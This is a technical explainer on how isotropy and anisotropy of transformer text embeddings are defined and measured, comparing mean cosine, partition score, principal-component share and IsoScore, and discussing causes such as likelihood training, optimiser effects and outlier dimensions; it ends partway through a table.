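# Global anisotropy and local isotropy in transformer text embeddings

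## What it means for text vectors to be isotropic

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, represent text as vectors, which are lists of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow from the origin of a space with that many dimensions. A set of vectors is isotropic when it favours no direction and anisotropic when it favours some directions over others. Text vectors tend to be anisotropic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that three language models produced for words drawn at random from a collection of sentences. In almost every layer the vectors pointed in similar directions, and in the last layer of one model, GPT-2, they pointed in almost the same direction. Researchers call this global anisotropy. Later work grouped such vectors into clusters and subtracted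 each cluster's mean, after which the vectors inside a cluster no longer shared a direction. Researchers call this local isotropy, and many take it as a sign of rich semantic structure.

Both results rest on a few definitions from linear algebra, and on a word, isotropy, that has more than one meaning.

### From tokens to text embeddings

A transformer works on tokens: words, or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It starts by looking up one vector for each token in an embedding matrix, a table with a row for every vocabulary entry. A stack of layers then modifies that vector. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which mixes in information from other tokens of the text, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to whatever came in. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024)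 writes the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the attention output and $f_i^l$ the feed-forward output for token $i$ at layer $l$. The vector $h_i^l$ is the token's hidden state at layer $l$, and layer 0 holds the looked-up vector before any layer has acted on it.

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales a vector and then adds a trained offset. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). In that paper, the final hidden state is the vector before this last normalisation, whereas in Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) it is the vector after. The offset is the same for every token, so choosing one or the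 other can shift the whole set of vectors.

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, called a static word vector, so *mouse* has the same vector in a text on rodents as in one on computers. Hidden states from layer 1 upward depend on the surrounding text, and a hidden state that represents a token in its context is called a contextual embedding. Ethayarajh's example is *dog* in two sentences, one about a panda dog on a road and the other about a dog trying to get some bacon. A model that produced the same vector for *dog* in both would not be using the context at all. Ethayarajh studied ELMo, an older recurrent network, and two twelve-layer transformers, BERT and GPT-2. BERT learns to fill in a masked word from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). GPT-2 learns to predict the next token from those on its left.

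Search engines and classifiers usually need one vector for a whole passage, called a text embedding. Pooling produces this vector from the hidden states. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) compares three pooling methods. The first takes the hidden state of the classification token, a marker at the start of every BERT input. The second, which is the default, averages the hidden states of all tokens, and the third keeps the largest value in each coordinate across all tokens. For models that read only from left to right, the last token's hidden state is another common choice, because it is the only one that depends on the whole text. *Sentence-BERT* also trains the network further so that the cosine similarity of two pooled vectors reflects how close the sentences are in meaning.

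### Cosine, mean and covariance

The case for comparing vectors in the first place comes from the distributional hypothesis, which linguists put forward in the 1950s: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In their chapter on embeddings, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with a toy count of how often *a*, *computer* and *pie* appear within four words of a target word. *Cherry* gets the vector (1, 0, 1), *strawberry* gets (0, 0, 2) and *digital* gets (0, 1, 0). The standard way to compare such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

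$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For *cherry* and *strawberry* this gives 2/(√2 × 2), or about 0.71, and for *cherry* and *digital* it gives 0. Only direction affects the result, so *strawberry* would score the same if its vector were ten times as long. Cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to +1 for identical ones. Text embeddings rarely use that whole range. In *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026), no cosine between two documents fell below zero.

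The mean cosine of a set of vectors is the average cosine similarity between randomly drawn pairs. It depends heavily on the model and the pooling method. Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026), in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, embedded the same 2,168 invoices from clients of a British accountancy firm in three ways. A small sentence transformer, trained with the *Sentence-BERT* method, gave a mean cosine of 0.282. DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT without that training, gave 0.933 with averaged hidden states and 0.992 with the classification token.

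Cosine looks at vectors from the origin. Two other quantities describe where a set of $n$ vectors lies and how it varies around that place:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad\qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^{\top}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean vector and $C$ is the covariance matrix, which has a row and a column for each coordinate. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, where a coordinate's variance is its average squared deviation from its mean. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together.

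The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which the set varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$. Rotating the axes onto the principal components makes every off-diagonal entry of $C$ zero. The variances can be very unequal. In the invoice study, 61 of 384 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the sentence transformer's vectors, and seven of 768 did so in DeBERTa's averaged vectors.

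### Two properties under one name

Ethayarajh calls vectors isotropic if their directions from the origin are uniformly distributed, which makes their mean cosine similarity zero. This is directional isotropy. *IsoScore*, by Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, uses the mathematical definition, under which a distribution is isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix. This property, variance isotropy, means that every dimension has the same variance and no two dimensions are correlated. It does not depend on the mean vector, and Rudman and colleagues hold that any score that changes when the mean moves is not a measure of isotropy.

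Four points in a plane are enough to show the difference between the two senses of isotropy. The points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) form six pairs. Four pairs are perpendicular, with cosine 0, and two are opposite, with cosine −1, so the average cosine is −2/6 = −1/3. The average is below zero only because there are few points; with more points spaced evenly around the circle, it rises towards zero. Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the set is isotropic in both senses.

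Adding (10, 10) to every point gives (11, 10), (10, 11), (9, 10) and (10, 9). From the origin, all four now lie in nearly the same direction, and the lowest of the six cosines is 180/181, or about 0.994. The distances between points are unchanged, and so is the covariance, because the mean also moves by (10, 10) and every difference $x_i - \mu$ stays the same. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) write the variance of a coordinate as half the average squared difference between pairs of points, which does not depend on the origin.

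The variances can also change while the cosines stay the same. Stretching the original points to (5, 0), (0, 1), (−5, 0) and (0, −1) leaves every cosine unchanged but makes the variance along the horizontal axis 25 times that along the vertical.

| Set of points | Average pairwise cosine | Variance, horizontal and vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.333 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shifted by (10, 10) | 0.997 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
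| Stretched horizontally | −0.333 | 12.5 and 0.5 |

Real models show both effects. Rudman and colleagues computed the mean vector of GPT-2's contextual embeddings on a corpus of Wikipedia text and found entries from −32.36 to 198.19, a far larger offset than in the toy example. The two properties can rank models in opposite orders. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured nineteen models on seven datasets of sentence pairs. E5-large, a model trained to produce text embeddings, had a mean cosine of 0.696, against 0.572 for the general language model Qwen 2.5-7B, so E5-large is more anisotropic by direction. Qwen is more anisotropic by variance, because a single coordinate held 15% of the variance in its vectors, compared with 0.2% in E5-large's.

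*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the same point. Meyer and Buys continued training nine language models on ten African languages and, in one condition, added a penalty on high cosine similarity. In Qwen3 8B, the mean cosine in the final layer fell by 0.691 on average, but the IsoScore, which measures from 0 to 1 how evenly variance spreads over the principal components, was unchanged to three decimal places.

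Authors still use "isotropy" without a qualifier for either property. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) takes a mean cosine of zero to indicate isotropy, whereas *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) defines isotropy by the variance. Machina and Mercer also write that the term has two meanings, but theirs are uniform directions and a stricter condition that requires uniform distances too. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a model is "isotropic" unless they know which quantity was computed.

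### Clusters, and measurement inside them

Both properties describe a set of vectors, and the answer depends on which set one chooses. A global measurement takes all the vectors at once, for instance every hidden state that a layer produces for a corpus. A local measurement takes one cluster at a time, a cluster being a group of vectors that lie closer to one another than to the rest. ("Local" has a different sense in Meyer and Buys, who apply it to cosine similarity because cosine compares individual pairs.)

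The usual way to find clusters is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ initial centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between vectors and their centres or leaves it unchanged. The final clusters can depend on the initial centres.

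A Gaussian mixture model replaces the centres with bell-shaped clouds. It treats the data as draws from $k$ normal distributions, each with its own mean $\mu_k$, covariance $C_k$ and share $\pi_k$ of the points:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, C_k)$$

The fitting procedure alternates between computing the probability that each cloud produced each vector and re-estimating the clouds' means, covariances and shares, using those probabilities as weights. A vector can therefore belong partly to several clusters, though analysts often assign it to the most probable one. Because each cloud has its own covariance, the clusters can be elongated or differ in size, whereas k-means tends to produce compact clusters of similar width.

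Neither method settles how many clusters there are. A common guide is the silhouette score, which Mickus and Attieh define from two average distances. For a vector $x$, the cohesion $\mathrm{coh}(x)$ is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and the separation $\mathrm{sep}(x)$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

$$\mathrm{silhouette}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{sep}(x) - \mathrm{coh}(x)}{\max\{\mathrm{sep}(x),\, \mathrm{coh}(x)\}}$$

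Silhouette values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, values near 0 mean overlapping ones, and a negative value means the vector lies closer to another cluster than to its own. Ceccherini and colleagues tried every number of clusters up to 60 and kept the one with the highest average silhouette. The best number was 59 for the sentence transformer and 2 for DeBERTa. With one format of the invoice text, the sentence transformer's best number was 60, the largest tried, so it might well have been higher in a wider search.

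To measure local isotropy, analysts usually take the vectors in one cluster, subtract the cluster's mean from each, and then compute the cosines between them, known as centred cosines. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with Gaussian mixture clusters of the text vectors inside an image generator, and turns the average into a local isotropy score. In the invoice data, the mean cosine over all pairs was 0.282. Within k-means clusters it was higher, at 0.708, as expected for vectors that lie close together. After Ceccherini and colleagues subtracted the cluster means, it was −0.015. Grouping therefore raised the mean cosine, and the entire fall came from moving the origin to each cluster's mean, the reverse of the four-point example.

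These distinctions matter in practice because many systems use cosine as a proxy for similarity of meaning. Parupudi notes that search, retrieval, clustering and paraphrase detection all depend on it. Yet in GPT-2's vectors, two random sentences have a mean cosine of 0.996. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, the median cosine between two random papers was 0.833, so a pair that scored 0.80 was less alike than a typical pair. Subtracting the mean, removing the leading principal component and rescaling each coordinate brought the median to −0.010.

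A shared offset can also change cosine scores by different amounts. Among the original four points, (1, 0) has cosine 0 with both (0, 1) and (0, −1). After the shift, its cosine is 0.995 with the first and 0.99999 with the second. A nearest-neighbour search by cosine would now rank the second higher, though the distances between the points are unchanged.

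## How the isotropy of a whole space is measured

A space can be anisotropic because its vectors are offset from the origin or because they spread unevenly across directions. Most studies use one of four scores to measure isotropy. Mean cosine similarity responds to the offset. The first principal component's share of the variance and IsoScore respond to the uneven spread. The partition score responds to both, and to the vectors' lengths.

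### Mean cosine of random pairs

Over $N$ random pairs of vectors from one layer, the mean cosine is

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(x_i, y_i)$$

Ethayarajh estimated the average cosine between random words from 1,000 sampled word vectors per layer and used it as a baseline. Suppose the vectors of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the context has hardly changed the word's vector. But if random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word are on average less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from each such average.

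Rudman and colleagues sampled 250,000 pairs and found models far less anisotropic by this score than earlier studies had. They attributed the difference to sampling noise in those studies, which drew as few as 1,000 pairs. But noise can explain only a small difference. The standard deviation of a cosine is at most 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

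What the score measures becomes clear if each vector is written as the mean plus a deviation, $x = \mu + u$ and $y = \mu + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent and average to zero. The dot product is then

$$x \cdot y = \|\mu\|^2 + \mu \cdot u + \mu \cdot v + u \cdot v$$

and the last three terms average to zero. The squared length of a vector averages $\|\mu\|^2 + T$, where $T$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. When many dimensions share the variance, dot products and lengths both stay close to their averages, so

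$$\overline{\cos} \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + T}$$

A normal cloud with variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's and GPT-2's vectors, has a total variance of 768. If its mean has length 27.7, the squared length is about 767, so the mean cosine is about 767 / (767 + 768), or 0.5. Dot products between vectors in this cloud average about 767 with a standard deviation of only 48, so the approximation is close. It gets worse when a few dimensions hold most of the variance, because the vectors' lengths then differ widely.

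Shifting all 768 coordinates by one standard deviation gives a mean of length √768, or about 27.7. Shifting a single coordinate by 27.7 and leaving the other 767 centred on zero gives a mean of the same length. The mean cosine is 0.5 in both cases, so the score can't be used to tell whether a model has one outlier dimension or a slight shift in every dimension.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports both the mean cosine and the mean-norm ratio, so its results can be used to check the formula. The ratio is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors, and its square should be close to the mean cosine if the vectors have similar lengths. Across the layers of CodeLlama, a code model, the ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 and its square from 0.72 to 0.98. The measured mean cosine ranges from 0.74 to 0.97.

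The formula also implies that a symmetric cloud with zero mean has a mean cosine of zero whatever its shape, so the score does not detect a stretch like the one in the four-point example.

### The partition score

The partition score comes from a theory of why word vectors work. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, modelled a text as the output of a topic vector $c$ that drifts slowly over the surface of a sphere. At each step the probability of a word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector. Turning these quantities into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over the vocabulary, the partition function:

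$$Z(c) = \sum_{w} \exp(c \cdot v_w)$$

Arora and colleagues proved that if the word vectors have no preferred direction, $Z(c)$ is nearly the same for almost every $c$. In a test with 1,000 random topic vectors, most values of $Z(c)$ fell within 10% of their average.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, turned this property into a score between 0 and 1:

$$I = \frac{\min_{\|c\|=1} Z(c)}{\max_{\|c\|=1} Z(c)}$$

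There are infinitely many unit vectors, so they evaluated $Z$ only on the eigenvectors of $V^{\top}V$, where the rows of $V$ are the word vectors. They then removed the mean and a few leading principal components from two sets of static word vectors. The score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

Replacing the exponential with the first terms of its series shows what moves the score. For $n$ vectors, Mu and Viswanath's second-order approximation, divided through by $n$, is

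$$I \approx \frac{1 - \|\mu\| + \sigma_{\min}^2/2n}{1 + \|\mu\| + \sigma_{\max}^2/2n}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of $V$. The ratio $\sigma^2/n$ is the average squared projection of the vectors onto the corresponding direction. The approximation equals 1 only if the mean is zero and all the singular values are equal. A low score can therefore come from an offset, an uneven spread or both.

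It can also come from long vectors. For a large centred normal cloud, the average of $\exp(c \cdot x)$ is $\exp(s/2)$, where $s$ is the variance along $c$. The score is then

$$I = \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{2}\right)$$

which depends on the difference between the largest and smallest variances and not on their ratio. A cloud with variances 4 and 1 scores 0.22. Halving every vector leaves the shape unchanged but makes the variances 1 and 0.25, and the score rises to 0.69. Doubling every vector gives 16 and 4, and the score falls to 0.002.

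The original theory does not have this problem because only the product $c \cdot v_w$ matters in it. Arora and colleagues therefore set the length of $c$ in their test to 4 divided by the average length of the word vectors, while Mu and Viswanath fixed it at 1. Mu and Viswanath's GloVe vectors have an average length of 8.30 and their word2vec vectors 2.04. The mean vectors have similar lengths relative to these averages, 0.38 for GloVe and 0.34 for word2vec, so much of the tenfold gap between the two original scores may reflect vector length.

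Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2023), in *Metrics for quantifying isotropy in high dimensional unsupervised clustering tasks*, remove both dependences by subtracting the mean from every vector and dividing by the average distance from the mean before computing $Z$. They note that a finite set of directions can only overestimate the true score, because it may miss the directions where $Z$ is smallest and largest, so the lower of two estimates is more accurate. Random directions usually gave more accurate estimates than eigenvectors in two-dimensional examples, but eigenvectors did better on a database of crystal structures with many more dimensions. There, two ways of encoding the crystals scored 0.942 and 0.180 with eigenvectors, against 0.992 and 0.682 with random directions. A drawback of the rescaled score is that its values often crowd near 1, and Durdy and colleagues treat differences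 of about 0.001 as notable.

### The share of the first principal component

A more direct way to look at the spread is to ask how much of the variance lies along the leading direction. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, subtract the mean, find the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting matrix and compute

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

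They compute this share for batches of at least 4,096 vectors and average the results for each layer. The share ranges from $1/d$ when the vectors spread equally in all $d$ dimensions to 1 when they all lie along a line.

Ethayarajh used the same ratio but defined it without a centring step, which can greatly change the result. In the 768-dimensional cloud with a mean of length 27.7, the centred share is 1/768, or 0.0013. Without centring, the leading direction is the direction of the mean, and its share is 0.5, the same as the mean cosine. An uncentred share therefore largely measures the offset, as the mean cosine does.

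The centred share does not measure how the remaining variance is distributed. For example, it is 0.1 for a cloud in 768 dimensions whose first component holds 10% of the variance and whose other 767 components divide the rest equally. It is also 0.1 for a cloud in which ten components hold 10% each and the other 758 hold none.

Rudman and colleagues consider a variant, the variance explained ratio, which adds up the first $k$ components, so the result depends on the choice of $k$.

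### IsoScore

IsoScore uses all the variances at once. Its published procedure for a cloud in $d$ dimensions is as follows:

1. Rotate the cloud onto its principal components and collect the variances in a vector $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d)$.
2. Rescale this vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, so that $\hat\lambda = \sqrt{d}\,\lambda / \|\lambda\|$.
3. Compute the isotropy defect, a scaled distance from the vector of ones: $\delta = \|\hat\lambda - \mathbf{1}\| \,/ \sqrt{2(d - \sqrt{d})}$.
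4. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions used: $k = \left(d - \delta^2 (d - \sqrt{d})\right)^2 / d$.
5. Map $k$ from the range 1 to $d$ onto the range 0 to 1: $\text{IsoScore} = (k - 1)/(d - 1)$.

The steps look intricate, but most of the terms cancel. Both $\hat\lambda$ and $\mathbf{1}$ have squared length $d$, so the squared distance between them is $2d - 2\sum_i \hat\lambda_i$. Dividing by $2(d - \sqrt d)$ to get $\delta^2$, and multiplying by $(d - \sqrt d)$ in step 4, leaves $d - \sum_i \hat\lambda_i$. The bracket in step 4 is therefore just $\sum_i \hat\lambda_i$, and

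$$k = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sum_i \lambda_i}{\|\lambda\|}\right)^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This is the participation ratio, $PR$, a standard count of how many dimensions carry variance. If $k$ dimensions have equal variance and the others have none, it equals $k$. IsoScore is the same count on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{PR - 1}{d - 1}$$

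For two dimensions with variances 4 and 1, the participation ratio is 25/17, or 1.47, and the score is 0.47. In the long procedure, the rescaled variances are 1.372 and 0.343, the defect is 0.698, and step 4 also gives 1.47.

Published values also agree with the short formula. For variances 3 and 1, Rudman and colleagues report that 1.6105 dimensions are used, and the formula gives 1.6. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) reports a score of 0.86 for a 768-dimensional cloud with variances 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four dimensions and 1 in the other 764, and the formula gives 0.87.

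Other authors have derived the same quantity in different ways. Mickus and Attieh show that the defect depends only on the angle between the variance vector and the vector of ones, and the squared cosine of that angle is $PR/d$. Durdy and colleagues borrow fractional anisotropy from medical imaging, where it describes how water diffuses through the brain. Its square is $1 - PR/d$.

Rudman and colleagues interpret the score as roughly the fraction of dimensions that the cloud uses uniformly. This reading holds when some variances are equal and the rest are zero, but it can mislead otherwise. Of the two clouds with a first-component share of 0.1, the one with ten active components has an IsoScore of 0.012. The other has 767 components of equal variance after the first, yet its IsoScore is only 0.117 because squaring the variances gives the largest one much more weight.

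Small samples lower the score. Rudman and Eickhoff took subsamples from their 768-dimensional cloud and found that IsoScore fell well below the true value unless the sample was much larger than the number of dimensions. For normal data the size of the error follows from the participation ratio. A sample of $n$ vectors gives approximately

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{PR} + \frac{1}{n}$$

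With 700 vectors, their cloud would score about 0.44 instead of 0.87. The error almost disappears when the true participation ratio is far below $n$. For example, a cloud with a ratio of 10 measures about 9.9 with 1,000 vectors. Rudman and Eickhoff warn that the problem affects nearly all earlier measurements, but it matters most for clouds close to round. Their remedy, IsoScore*, blends the covariance matrix of the small sample with one from a larger sample, which had 75,000 vectors in their test. They designed it for training, where each step uses only a small batch.

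### Three clouds compared

Three clouds of points in 768 dimensions show how the scores differ. The centred ball has its mean at the origin and variance 1 in every dimension. The shifted ball is the same cloud moved a distance of 277. The line is normally distributed along one axis through the origin and has the same total variance, 768.

| Score | Centred ball | Shifted ball | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
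| Mean cosine | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Partition score | 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| First-component share, centred | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the shifted ball is anisotropic by mean cosine. Two random points on the line are equally likely to be on the same side of the origin, with cosine 1, or on opposite sides, with cosine −1, so their mean cosine is 0. Only the line is anisotropic by IsoScore, because moving the ball does not change its variances. The centred first-component share agrees with IsoScore here.

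The partition score is low for both the shifted ball and the line, so a low score cannot distinguish them. The score can also be high for a cloud that occupies only one dimension. If the points on the line are close enough to the origin to have a variance of 0.01, the score is 0.995.

### The tests of Rudman and colleagues

Rudman and colleagues argued that every earlier score fails as a measure of isotropy. They derived six requirements from the covariance definition and generated artificial point clouds to test each requirement. They then compared IsoScore with four other scores: mean cosine, the partition score, the variance explained ratio and an estimate of intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud locally).

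| Clouds | Required result | Scores that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Round, 10 dimensions; every coordinate of the mean goes from 0 to 20 | No change | Mean cosine, partition score |
| Round, 5 dimensions; variance goes from 1 to 25 | No change | Mean cosine, partition score |
| 10 dimensions; one variance goes from 1 to 75, the others stay at 1 | Steady fall towards 0 | Mean cosine, variance explained, intrinsic dimension |
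| Correlated, 2 dimensions; rotated by 120° and 240° | No change | Partition score |
| 25 dimensions; $k$ equal variances, the others 0 | Linear rise with $k$ | All except IsoScore |
| A line of 1,000 points through a ball that grows to 150,000 points | Rise from 0 to 1, passing 0.5 at equal numbers | Mean cosine, variance explained |

The results are weaker evidence against these measures than the table suggests. If isotropy is defined by direction, a score should change with the mean, so the first test can't decide between the two definitions. Mean cosine fails the second test only because the clouds have a mean of 3 in every coordinate. The approximation from the start of this section predicts that it falls from 0.9 to about 0.26 as the variance grows. If the clouds were centered at the origin, it would stay at 0.

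The change in partition score under rotation seems to come from how the score was computed. The test cloud has variances 1.8 and 0.2 along its principal components, so its partition score should be $\exp(-0.8)$, or 0.449. Rudman and colleagues found 0.445 for the original cloud and 0.446 after aligning it with its components, but 0.673 and 0.669 for the two rotated copies. The score should not have changed, because the eigenvectors rotate with the cloud. Directions 30 degrees away from the principal components would give 0.670, which suggests that the rotated runs used the wrong directions. These figures also undercut the paper's claim that the partition score indicates maximal isotropy whenever the mean is zero, since this cloud is centred and scores well below 1.

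The score for the mixture of a line and a ball also depends on the variance chosen for the line relative to the ball. With equal numbers of points in each, IsoScore is 0.5 if the variance along the line is three times the ball's variance in each direction, and 0.83 if the two variances are equal. IsoScore therefore does not measure the fraction of points in the ball, and a longer or shorter line would have moved the crossing.

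The test with $k$ equal variances is the strongest argument for IsoScore if the aim is to measure variance isotropy. Only IsoScore, among the scores compared, rises in proportion to the number of dimensions in use, and mean cosine does not change with that number at all.

### What recent papers use

Researchers still use the older scores despite this argument. The local isotropy score that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025 uses cosines, and the study of code models reports both the mean cosine over 10,000 pairs and the mean-norm ratio. The last two both measure the offset, so their agreement adds little evidence about the spread.

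Meyer and Buys compute mean cosine from 1,000 pairs of tokens and IsoScore from 5,000 tokens. The sample size limits how high the IsoScore can go. Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, and 5,000 vectors drawn from a perfectly isotropic normal distribution with that many dimensions would score only about 0.55. This error affects differences between strongly anisotropic layers much less.

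The partition score also remains in use. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SemPA*, fine-tuned two Llama models to produce better sentence embeddings and reported the score alongside uniformity, which uses only vectors scaled to length 1 and falls as they spread out. With Llama 3 8B, the new method improved both scores over averaged hidden states, raising the partition score from 0.41 to 0.53 and lowering uniformity from −0.81 to −2.33. An intermediate method takes the last token's hidden state after a prompt that asks for the sentence's meaning in one word. With Llama 2 7B, it improved uniformity over averaging, from −0.76 to −1.01, but lowered the partition score from 0.428 to 0.417.

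## How widespread global anisotropy is and where it comes from

Most later work on anisotropy in transformers builds on measurements that Ethayarajh published in 2019. Ethayarajh used text from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, where the same words recur in different sentences, and kept only words that appeared in at least five distinct contexts. The mean cosine similarity between random words was above zero in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters and ignores the context. Almost all the higher layers were more anisotropic than the input layers, so Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation, or at least a by-product of it.

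Ethayarajh measured baseline-adjusted cosines between uses of the same word, and also how well one static vector could replace all of a word's contextual embeddings. The second measure is the first principal component's share of the uncentred variance in a matrix of the word's vectors from all its sentences, minus the same share for a matrix of random words' vectors. On average it was under 5% in every layer of all three models. Ethayarajh concluded that a static vector would be a poor substitute, and that the models do not simply pick from a short list of vectors, one for each sense of a word.

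A low adjusted share, such as the 5% figure, is evidence of strong context dependence only in layers with a modest baseline. An uncentred share largely measures the vectors' offset from the origin. In GPT-2's last layer, random words have a cosine near 1, so the baseline is also near 1, and the adjusted share would be close to zero even for a word with exactly the same vector in every sentence.

Since 2019, researchers have traced anisotropy to the training objective, a few outlier dimensions, self-attention, and the way gradients shape the weights.

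### Training by likelihood

In 2019 Jun Gao and colleagues described what they called the representation degeneration problem. Their argument concerns the unembedding matrix. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_j$ the row of the matrix for token $j$, the model gives that token the probability

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(h \cdot w_j)}{\sum_k \exp(h \cdot w_k)}$$

Maximum likelihood training raises the probability of the token that came next. A rare token $j$ almost never comes next, so training keeps lowering $h \cdot w_j$, whatever $h$ is.

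As Machina and Mercer summarise the proof, the best position for such a token's vector lies in a direction that has a negative dot product with every hidden state. The final layer normalisation usually guarantees that this direction exists. It standardises the coordinates of its input so that they add up to zero, multiplies coordinate $i$ by a trained gain $g_i$ and adds a trained offset $b_i$. The output therefore satisfies

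$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i}$$

for every token in every text. Unless the right-hand side happens to be zero, the vector with entries $1/g_i$, or its negative, has a negative dot product with every final hidden state. Rare tokens can all lower their probability by moving that way, so their vectors bunch together. Many models also use one matrix for both input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings, and in those models the bunching affects the input vectors as well.

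A single training step shows how this might happen. With learning rate $\delta$, plain gradient descent changes the vectors by

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \delta\,(p_j - y_j)\,h$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Every token except the correct one moves away from $h$. Daniel Biś and colleagues named this the common enemy effect in 2021 and argued that it makes the embeddings drift together.

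The formula does not fully support that argument. The probabilities $p_j$ add up to 1 and so do the $y_j$, so the changes to all the vectors add up to zero. Plain gradient descent can push rare tokens one way and frequent tokens the other, but it cannot move the mean of the table. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the drift to the optimiser. Most transformers are trained with Adam, which scales each parameter's step by a running average of its past squared gradients. Each token's vector then has its own step size, so the changes no longer cancel. The proposed fix, Coupled Adam, averages these running averages over the whole vocabulary and uses the result for every token, so the changes cancel again.

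Other evidence on the likelihood account is mixed. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tracked groups of tokens of different frequency early in training, and hypothesises that the vectors of rare tokens degenerate first and cause the rest to degenerate. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) trained a BART model from random initial weights to summarise news articles. The model's embeddings had visibly degenerated after 1,000 steps and nearly formed a narrow cone after 3,000. A pre-trained BART did not degenerate in this way, so the training objective alone does not determine whether embeddings degenerate.

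Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured three such models, ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM, and found they seemed even more anisotropic than comparable word- or subword-based models. They also note that a drift in the output table would not obviously carry over to hidden states in earlier layers.

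### Outlier dimensions

The mean cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it is possible to compute how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine of two vectors $x$ and $y$ into one term for each coordinate:

$$\frac{x_j\, y_j}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

They then averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. If anisotropy were spread evenly over 768 coordinates, each would contribute about 0.13% of the total. Their results for some of the most anisotropic layers look very different:

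| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
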